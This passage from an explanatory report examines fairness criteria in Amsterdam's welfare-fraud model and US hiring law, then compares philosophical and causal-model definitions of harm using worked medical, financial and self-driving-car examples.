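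The choice of denominator mattered because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Equalizing the false positive share, which counts wrongly flagged people as a fraction of all applicants, therefore leaves the false positive rates unequal. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7 percent to match the Dutch share. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, 34 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch would still have been flagged, a difference ProPublica would have called biased.

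Dutch law gave Amsterdam little help with this decision. The Netherlands has had official guidance on non-discrimination in algorithms since 2021, and the city wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. But according to TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far fairness measurements overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

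#### Reweighting, and the pilot

When the city tested the model in 2022, the false positive share was about 30 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for applicants with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not.

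An invented example shows the textbook form of the method. Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases are recorded as deserving investigation. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes both groups count as 50. The remaining 60 Western and 40 non-Western cases get weights of 0.83 and 1.25, so they also count as 50 each, and the weighted data contain no difference in base rates for the model to learn. Whether this removes caseworkers' prejudice or gives the model a false picture of the applicants depends on whether the recorded difference is real, which is the question Friedler and colleagues' two views differ on.

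The correction worked by the city's criterion, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a tool that is far from equality can sometimes improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

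The city began a live pilot in 2023. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. After nearly 1,600 applications, the reporters found that the bias had reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look.

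The extra flags were probably due in part to a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary use. A higher cutoff could have corrected the number of flags but might not have corrected the reversal, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been noise. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22 percent gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the women, and a gap at least that large would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated both groups identically. The city's own account, on Openresearch.Amsterdam, is more cautious about bias than the reporters' and more favorable to the model. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive and reports that the model appeared to do better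 than the old method, with fewer false positives. The two accounts can't both be right about performance, but in both, the city couldn't show that the model was free of discrimination.

This led Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, to stop the pilot in November 2023, and the city council backed him the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

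#### Who was asked

Officials chose the criterion after the people it was meant to protect had rejected the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. The city removed variables such as year of birth in response, but continued the project. City council members learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

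Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that fixing this could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. This is a practical example of Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem about finite checklists. He thought the city had done everything the responsible AI literature recommends, but that the project was a bad idea.

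Amsterdam still did not have a fair process after it stopped the model. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### What American employment law measures

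American employment law has used a version of demographic parity since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, if the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of *adverse impact*. If Ashton and Burley were ethnic groups instead of towns, the employer's original tool would have selected 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.8.

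The employer would not automatically lose. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, allows a practice with a *disparate impact* if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer could answer that 80 percent of the people selected from each group would pass the course. The law therefore considers demographic parity first and predictive accuracy second. Unequal selection rates raise the question of whether the test is justified, and the employer can answer with evidence that it predicts performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, puts the question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

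The four-fifths threshold is a convention, and because it is a ratio, it gives odd results when hiring rates are very low or very high. An employer that hires 4 percent of one group and 3 percent of another fails, although the difference is one person in a hundred, while an employer that hires 90 percent and 73 percent passes with a difference of 17 in a hundred.

#### New York City's Local Law 144

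New York City adopted only the first half of this procedure. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For tools that produce scores, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. It also does not require anyone to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

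The city's legislators chose the measure, but employers initially decide whether the law covers their software, because the city's rules apply only to tools that outweigh or largely replace human judgment. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs don't count, but an outsider can't tell which. An employer with a low ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit.

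The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

#### The federal retreat

The federal government has meanwhile been abandoning the rule that New York copied. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the office objects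 to liability based on unequal effects alone. Under the opinion, common selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and the person suing would have to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Under the guidelines, the employer must first justify a test that produces unequal results.

Former leaders of the federal agencies have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on unequal treatment and on unequal impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

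Agencies acted quickly on the opinion. The federal government's personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules effective July 31, and in August the Labor Department published a rule removing its version. On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule, expected to take effect in January 2027, to withdraw the parts of its version that interpret the law. Twelve days later the EEOC's commissioners voted 2 to 1 to withdraw guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records. That guidance rested largely on concern about disparate impact.

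Title VII itself has not changed. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. But these claims may be harder to prove. The EEOC also proposes to end its workforce reports and the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements. The National Law Review warns that this could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data. A selection-rate ratio is one of the simplest fairness measures to calculate, but it requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

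### What the public prefers

If experts and officials can't settle on a criterion, they could ask the people affected by the decisions. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online participants pairs of predictors that made different mistakes and asked which one discriminated more. The researchers chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the criterion that best matched that person's judgments. Demographic parity was the best match for most participants, whether the predictors assessed the risk of crime or of skin cancer. It was still the most common best match when the researchers explained the other criteria.

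This result is awkward given the objections to demographic parity in predicting crime and screening for disease. Participants may have cared about equal selection for its own sake, or they may have used the comparison that is easiest to see. The explanations make the second possibility less likely but don't rule it out.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 participants to each compare two models for granting bail. One model equalized a property across races and let a second property differ, and the other did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, the share of people granted bail, and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, which is closer to ProPublica's position than to Northpointe's.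 But no preference was overwhelming, and on every trade-off a sizable minority strongly preferred the other side.

Preferences also depend on what the decision is and how researchers describe the options. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena et al., 2019) asked people how to divide loan money between two applicants, and they preferred to split it in proportion to each applicant's chance of repaying. This differs from both demographic parity and equal error rates. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites earlier work in which members of the public interpreted the same metric differently depending on how it was explained. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke et al., 2022), a review of 58 studies, found that researchers define and measure perceived fairness in many different ways, and that almost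 all the evidence comes from Western democracies.

A city that ran such a survey before building a model would therefore learn which criterion most respondents favored for one decision, described in one way. It would also have to decide what to do about respondents who disagreed, and whether to offer "none of these" as an answer. Even when most of Harrison and colleagues' participants considered a bail model fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it was preferable to a human judge.

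## How has harm been defined formally?

The fairness criteria that institutions chose between all compare groups, whereas most definitions of harm compare how one person's life went with how it would have gone otherwise. *Harm*, by the philosopher Hanna (2015), formulates the *counterfactual comparative account* as the view that an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off had it not occurred. An antibiotic that saved a patient's life but damaged his hearing did not harm him overall, because he would have died without it.

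The counterfactual account of harm compares a person's welfare after an event with what it would have been without the event. To work out what would have happened, philosophers usually imagine the course of events most like the actual one, apart from the event in question. The account relies on other theories to determine what makes a life go better or worse. It also ignores intention and blame, so a boulder that falls on someone harms him as much as one that somebody pushed. This makes it a good starting point for a formula, which only has to subtract one level of welfare from another. Adam Wingårdh, a philosophy student at the London School of Economics, still calls accounts of this kind dominant in a new paper, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

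### The cannonball and the golf clubs

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley raised what he considered two very serious objections to the comparative account. In the first, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the comparative account it did not harm him. Philosophers call this problem *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same result.

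The problem also arises in more realistic cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone meant to protect refugees from rebels who are about to massacre them. The drone misidentifies the refugees' camp as the rebels' camp and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the comparative account the drone harmed none of them.

Bradley's other objection is that the comparative account counts some failures to benefit as harm. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but keeps them after the Joker persuades him to. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept them, so on the comparative account Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

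Hanna replies that the account does not turn every missed opportunity for kindness into a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have stayed undecided or never thought of the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. The golf clubs are different because Batman already intended to give them to Robin. Hanna accepts that if Batman would have done so, his change of mind harmed Robin. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin only by getting Batman to change his mind, so the change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Hanna thinks the harm was small and Batman may have done nothing wrong. He suspects people resist calling it harm because they tend to save the word for wrongdoing.

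Anyone who doubts that the Joker harmed Robin can reject this argument. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem distinguishes harm from failure to benefit by asking what was already on course to happen. Stopping Robin from getting clubs he was about to receive looks like harm, while not stepping in to get them for him looks like a failure to benefit. This amounts to choosing a baseline, and people can disagree about what was on course to happen.

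Hanna answers the preemption problem by distinguishing overall harm, which takes everything into account, from harm in some respect. An event can be bad for Batman in one respect even if it leaves him no worse off on balance. A more recent proposal, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, also defines harm by comparison, but it would compare an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises about the person's good.

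### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers think harm should not be defined by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In an example by Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast river, and Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, breaking the arm. Betty is far better off than she would have been, but Shiffrin thinks Veronica harmed her. On Shiffrin's account, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will, whatever the alternative would have been. Elizabeth Harman defends a related view, that harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state.

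Views like Harman's handle both of Bradley's cases easily. The heart attack caused Batman's death, which is bad for him whether or not a cannonball was on its way, and going without golf clubs is not a bad state. But Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) gives two counterexamples in which someone is harmed without ending up in a bad state. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed, at least slightly, but is still extremely well off. A brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence harms him, although average intelligence is not a bad state.

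Conversely, people can end up in a bad state without anyone harming them. In another of Rabenberg's examples, a wizard of modest talent conjures a new arm for someone who has lost one, but the new arm hurts when raised and often goes numb. The wizard has caused a bad state, a faulty arm, but has plainly not harmed anyone. He would have if he had supplied a perfect arm and later made it faulty. Rabenberg concludes that judging whether someone has suffered harm requires knowing something about how their condition came about, not only what it is.

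Bradley concluded that philosophers should give up the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble", and replace it with "other more well-behaved notions". *A Simple Analysis of Harm* compares the comparative account with the view that harming is causing a bad state, and concludes that probably neither is true.

Bradley set demanding standards for a theory of harm. According to Rabenberg, he proposed seven tests. The theory should match clear cases, apply to different kinds of beings, avoid assuming that harming is wrong, explain what all harms have in common, and take no position on what well-being consists of. It should also make harm something worth caring about for one's own sake and something moral rules could sensibly restrict. Rabenberg wonders how the last test, read strongly, can fit with the test against assuming that harming is wrong. Bradley argued from cases and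 did not rule out a better definition that could pass every test.

An engineer who only has to prove that a robot will not collide with anything can follow Bradley's advice. A lawyer would find that harder, because the word "harm" appears throughout the rules that engineers have to follow. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

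### Causal models

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) and Beckers and colleagues (2022) argued that philosophers had trouble defining harm partly because they left the word "cause" undefined. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues pointed out that the hard cases about harm are the same ones that researchers on causation had already studied. Both groups use *causal models*, sets of variables and equations that specify what would happen if any variable were set to another value.

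Richens and colleagues' main example is small enough to write out. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated, and there are two treatments. Patients differ in three hidden traits. Half are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated. Treatment 1 has no effect on the 40 percent who are resistant to it, and treatment 2 kills the 20 percent who are allergic to it. The model assumes that the traits are independent of one another. Let $T$ be the treatment, with 0 for none, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if not. The equation for $Y$ is:

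$$Y = 1 \text{ if } \begin{cases} \text{robust} & \text{when } T=0 \\ \text{robust or not resistant} & \text{when } T=1 \\ \text{not allergic} & \text{when } T=2 \end{cases}$$

We can find out what would have happened to a patient by keeping her traits fixed, changing $T$ and recalculating $Y$. A robust, allergic patient who takes treatment 2 and dies would have lived with $T=0$, because she is robust. The treatment is a *but-for cause* of her death, an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. The same calculation for 100 patients gives the following.

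| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with the treatment and would live without it | 50 | 40 |
| Die with the treatment but would live without it | 0 | 10 |
| Live with the treatment but would die without it | 30 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total who live with the treatment | 80 | 80 |

A clinical trial would find that 80 percent of patients survive with either treatment, compared with 50 percent without. It could not supply the numbers in the first four rows, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. Those numbers come from the model's assumptions about the hidden traits. If the only allergic patients were people who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would kill nobody who would have lived untreated. If they were all robust, it would kill 20 such people in every 100 patients. The survival rates fit both possibilities and everything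 in between, and they allow the same range for treatment 1. A doctor would therefore need other evidence, such as how the drugs work, to know which one kills people.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a number. The user chooses a baseline, which the paper calls the *default action* and writes as $\bar{a}$. Let $U(a,y)$ be the utility to the person, or how good things are for them, when the action is $a$ and the outcome is $y$. Leaving out the person's known characteristics, which the full version includes, the harm is

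$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}}=y^* \mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar{a},y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ stands for each outcome that the default action might have produced. The formula weights how much better off the person would have been under each of these outcomes by the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. The "max" replaces negative amounts with zero, so cases in which the default would have been worse do not cancel out the harm. Those cases count toward a separate measure of benefit, $b$, which swaps the two utilities. An action's *expected harm* is the average of $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

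If surviving counts as 1 and dying as 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. Their expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. In both cases the benefit minus the harm is 0.3, which is the increase in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar{a}]=\mathbb{E}[b \mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$$

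The proof is short because any difference equals its positive part minus its negative part. The equation shows that someone who only maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1, because increasing harm and benefit by the same amount leaves expected utility unchanged.

To express a preference for treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

$$V(a,y)=U(a,y)-\lambda\,h(a,y)$$

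The number $\lambda$ is the decision-maker's *harm aversion*. When it is zero, harm counts only through its effect on utility. When it is positive, each unit of expected harm has to bring $1+\lambda$ units of expected benefit to be worthwhile. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so a doctor with any harm aversion would choose treatment 1. If only treatment 2 were available, the doctor would still prefer it to no treatment as long as $\lambda$ was below 3, because it saves four people for each one it kills. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$ without help from the mathematics, just as Darlington wanted institutions to choose how much to value a diverse intake.

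#### Harm and risk

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice. The expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20. One that also penalizes the variance of the return never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. The trade leaves Alice's original risk in place, and this assistant counts that risk against the trade, so it prefers to change the size of the investment or cancel it. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone counts no harm from the trade, because Alice gets $10 more however the market moves.

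But even this assistant gives up the higher return to avoid harm only when $\lambda$ is above about 12. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900, with an expected harm of about $158. An assistant with $\lambda = 10$ would therefore multiply Alice's investment by 20, and if the original investment would have lost $100, she would lose $2,000. Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about what goes wrong when an assistant's objective ignores counterfactuals.

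#### Choosing the default and the path

In the golf clubs case, the choice of default determines whether keeping the clubs is harmful. If Batman has no obligation to give Robin the clubs, the default is to keep them. Keeping them matches the default, so the harm is zero. In Richens and colleagues' version, the person withholding the clubs could instead be a shop clerk whose customer has already paid. The default is then to hand them over, so keeping them is harmful.

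The same inaction can count as harm by one person but not by another, because their defaults differ. Suppose a patient with the disease dies untreated. If a doctor should have given her treatment 1, that treatment is the doctor's default. Her death indicates that she was not robust, and treatment 1 saves 60 percent of such patients, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. A passing stranger's default is to do nothing, so the stranger's harm is zero. Richens and colleagues add that the stranger's inaction may still be morally reprehensible.

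A default alone is not enough to handle preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Without Alice's theft, Bob would still have lost the clubs, so the formula above gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore define a second measure, *path-specific harm*, which includes only some of the ways an action affects the outcome. In this case the user leaves out the path through Eve, so the calculation removes Alice's theft but still has Eve steal nothing, as actually happened. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so by this measure Alice harmed him.

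Beckers and colleagues object that users can tailor the answer by choosing which paths to include. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to choose a comparison treatment, and sometimes which paths to include. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a company that wants to certify its own system has an incentive to choose the path with the smallest harm.

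#### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their measure on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a published model, fitted to data from several randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at a given daily dose. In the model, the average improvement follows a curve, and the response to the drug varies randomly around it. The utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The drug therefore harms a patient if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without it.

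The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda=100$, the best dose dropped to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2 percent of the average improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 percent cut it by 90 percent. Near 19.3 mg the average improvement hardly changes, but responses vary more as the dose increases. A doctor who considered only the average would therefore accept a good deal of extra harm for almost no extra benefit.

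These percentages are relative, and the expected harm may have been small to begin with. It took a $\lambda$ of 100 to move the dose by 2 mg, which suggests the harm was small compared with the benefit. The utility also leaves out side effects, which for many patients would be the main reason to want a lower dose. The calculation assumes that the random part of the model describes how individual patients respond, but in an analysis that pools several trials, such variation often reflects differences between the trials instead. The experiment shows that the measure can change a realistic decision, but, as with the two treatments, nobody can check the harm figures against patients.

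### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues also use causal models, but they want to establish whether harm occurred before asking how much. Their definition differs from the comparative account by replacing but-for causation with a broader notion, *actual causation*, and by using a level of welfare instead of an action as the baseline.

The definition of actual causation comes from earlier work by Halpern, who co-wrote the paper. Suppose that an event $x$ and an outcome $o$ both happened. Then $x$ rather than an alternative $x'$ caused $o$ rather than another outcome $o'$ if changing $x$ to $x'$, while holding some set of other variables $W$ at their actual values, would have led to $o'$. A further condition excludes irrelevant events from the cause. If $W$ is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test. Holding other variables fixed can identify causes that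 the but-for test misses.

The model also needs a variable for the outcome, a utility $u$ for each possible outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a *default utility* $d$. An event $x$ that led to outcome $o$ harmed a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o)<d$.
- **H2.** There are an alternative event $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, with $u(o)<u(o')$.

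The event *strictly* harmed the person if a third condition also holds for that alternative:

- **H3.** The person would have done no worse under $x'$. If $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed, then $u(o)\le u(o'')$.

H2 is close to a definition by another philosopher, Thomas Bontly, and H1 is the main addition. H1 alone is not enough. For some incurable diseases, an operation can give only temporary relief. If the default is to be alive and healthy, a patient is below it even after the operation succeeds, so H1 holds. But no alternative would have been better for her, so H2 fails, and the surgeon did not harm her.

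#### Batman again

For the heart attack, let $H$ be 1 if Batman has one, and let $C$ be 1 if the cannonball hits him. $S$ is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and $D$ is 1 if he dies. The equations are

$$S=H, \qquad K=C \text{ and not } S, \qquad D=S \text{ or } K$$

Under the middle equation, a cannonball can't kill a man who is already dead. In the actual case, $H$, $C$, $S$ and $D$ were all 1, and $K$ was 0. Changing only $H$ to 0 makes $S$ equal to 0, so the cannonball kills Batman and $D$ is still 1. The heart attack therefore fails the but-for test. But if $H$ is changed to 0 while $K$ is held at its actual value of 0, nothing kills Batman and $D$ is 0. The heart attack therefore caused his death, which satisfies H2. If the default is that he is alive, H1 holds too. H3 also holds, because he would have been equally dead without the heart attack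 and H3 allows equal outcomes.

In the golf clubs example, a but-for test is enough to show that H2 holds, because Robin would have had the clubs if Batman had not decided to keep them. Whether H1 holds depends on the default. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at not having them, and Batman did not harm him. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default is then that Robin gets clubs, and Batman harmed him by keeping them.

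Beckers and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is the waiter's income with a tip, so Batman harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is the waiter's income without one, so Batman did not harm him. The equations and utilities can be the same in both countries and in the golf clubs case, so only the default $d$ accounts for the different verdicts.

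| Case and default | H1 | H2 | H3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack; default is being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| Golf clubs; default is having none | No | Yes | Yes | No harm |
| Golf clubs for a longtime caddy; default is getting them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| No tip in the United States; default is a tip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| No tip in Europe; default is no tip | No | Yes | Yes | No harm |
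| Car hits the fence; default is no injury | Yes | Yes | No | Harm, but not strict harm |

#### The car and the fence

The last row shows the purpose of H3. Bob's self-driving car detects a stopped car ahead on the highway and is 8 seconds from hitting it. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting Bob, the software steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If the software had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

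Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stopped car and 1 if he is unhurt. The test for H2 holds fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stopped car, and changes the software's action from steering into the fence to doing nothing. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. With no injury as the default, the software harmed him. But without that fact held fixed, doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so H3 fails and the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can admit that its software harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

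H2 compares what happened with an impossible scenario in which the car does nothing yet doesn't hit what is in front of it. The method that gives the right answer about Batman also produces scenarios like this one. H3 corrects for this by using what would really have happened as the comparison, but only for strict harm.

Bob, however, claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle and returned to his lane. The model then needs a third option, alerting the driver. If Bob is right, that option would have left him unhurt, so H3 holds and the software strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle who is right. In their model, the disagreement is about which options to include and about a factual claim regarding Bob's reflexes, which a court could investigate.

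The same choice arises when Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of the river. If the model includes only this rescue and letting Betty drown, Veronica did not harm her. If it also includes a rescue without injury, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is a rescue without injury, but not if it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the second default quite defensible, since a drowning person presumably cares only about getting out alive.

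#### What a program would need

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default $d$, which they regard as an advantage. Under this definition, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life can accept the same equations but disagree about the default. That may describe the dispute accurately, but someone would have to choose a default before a program could check for harm.

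The program might also need a lot of time, because testing H2 may require trying many combinations of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as a DP-complete problem, and therefore at least as hard as the NP-complete problem that came up in the search for fair risk scores. They expect the models people use for harm to have few enough variables for a program to check every possibility. This is realistic for a dispute about one accident, but less so for a system that acts on thousands of variables at once.

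In a companion paper they also measure the size of a harm. According to Richens and colleagues' summary, the size for a given alternative is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

and the total is the largest value over all the alternatives. The default caps the comparison, so missing out on a windfall above $d$ does not increase the harm. Where Richens and colleagues compare an outcome with the result of one chosen action, this measure looks for the best alternative up to the cap, which is one reason why the two definitions can disagree. The groups also differ on how to combine harms. Richens and colleagues weight each possible harm by its probability and add the results, while Beckers and colleagues argue that a probability-weighted sum is not always appropriate when an action puts many people at risk.

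## Do the definitions of harm disagree about the same case?

The two teams that defined harm with causal models disagree about the treatments that each save 80 percent of patients from a disease that kills half of the untreated. Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) put the figures at 16 percent for treatment 1 and 20 percent for treatment 2. Both teams assume the same facts about the patients, so the difference comes entirely from their definitions.

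### Where the four figures come from

The three hidden traits in Richens and colleagues' model (robustness to the disease, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2) divide 1,000 patients into the six kinds below.

| Patients | Traits | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Robust, not allergic | Live | Live | Live |
| 100 | Robust, allergic | Live | Live | Die |
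| 240 | Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | Die | Live | Live |
| 60 | Not robust, not resistant, allergic | Die | Live | Die |
| 160 | Not robust, resistant, not allergic | Die | Die | Live |
| 40 | Not robust, resistant, allergic | Die | Die | Die |

Richens and colleagues count only patients who die but would have lived untreated. There are 100 such patients under treatment 2, shown in the second row, and none under treatment 1.

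Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility. Every death falls below that default, so a treatment harms everyone whose death it causes. Treatment 1 leaves 200 people dead, and 160 of them would have lived with treatment 2. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did, and treatment 1 did not cause their deaths because it doesn't interfere with their disease, so it harms 16 percent of patients. Treatment 2 also leaves 200 people dead, but it kills them before the disease can, as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball arrived. It therefore causes all 200 deaths, including those of people the disease would have killed, and harms 20 percent of patients.

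Beckers and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of baseline, kind of causation and set of alternatives. Neither team varies these choices one at a time, but the table of patients makes that possible. The table below shows the shares when the default utility stays at "cured" and the other two choices change, with treatment 1 first in each cell.

| | But-for causation | Actual causation |
|---|---|---|
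| Compare only with no treatment | 0% and 10% | 0% and 20% |
| Compare with every option | 16% and 16% | 16% and 20% |

Treatment 1 counts as harmful only when treatment 2 is among the alternatives, because the patients treatment 1 fails to save would also have died untreated. The kind of causation matters only for treatment 2, which kills some patients.

The baseline matters most. Suppose each patient's default utility is the utility they would have had without treatment, which Beckers and colleagues allow. A patient who would have died untreated then has death as the default and can't fall below it. Even with actual causation and all three options, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms only the 100 robust, allergic patients. Richens and colleagues report the same figures, so the choice of baseline can account for the whole disagreement.

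Beckers and colleagues consider the no-treatment baseline highly problematic, because under it a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By their own definition, treating nobody would harm 46 percent of patients, since 460 of the 500 who died would have lived with one treatment or the other. The objection is strong against anyone who wants only to minimize harm, but weaker against Richens and colleagues, whose moderately harm-averse doctor would still choose treatment 2 over no treatment.

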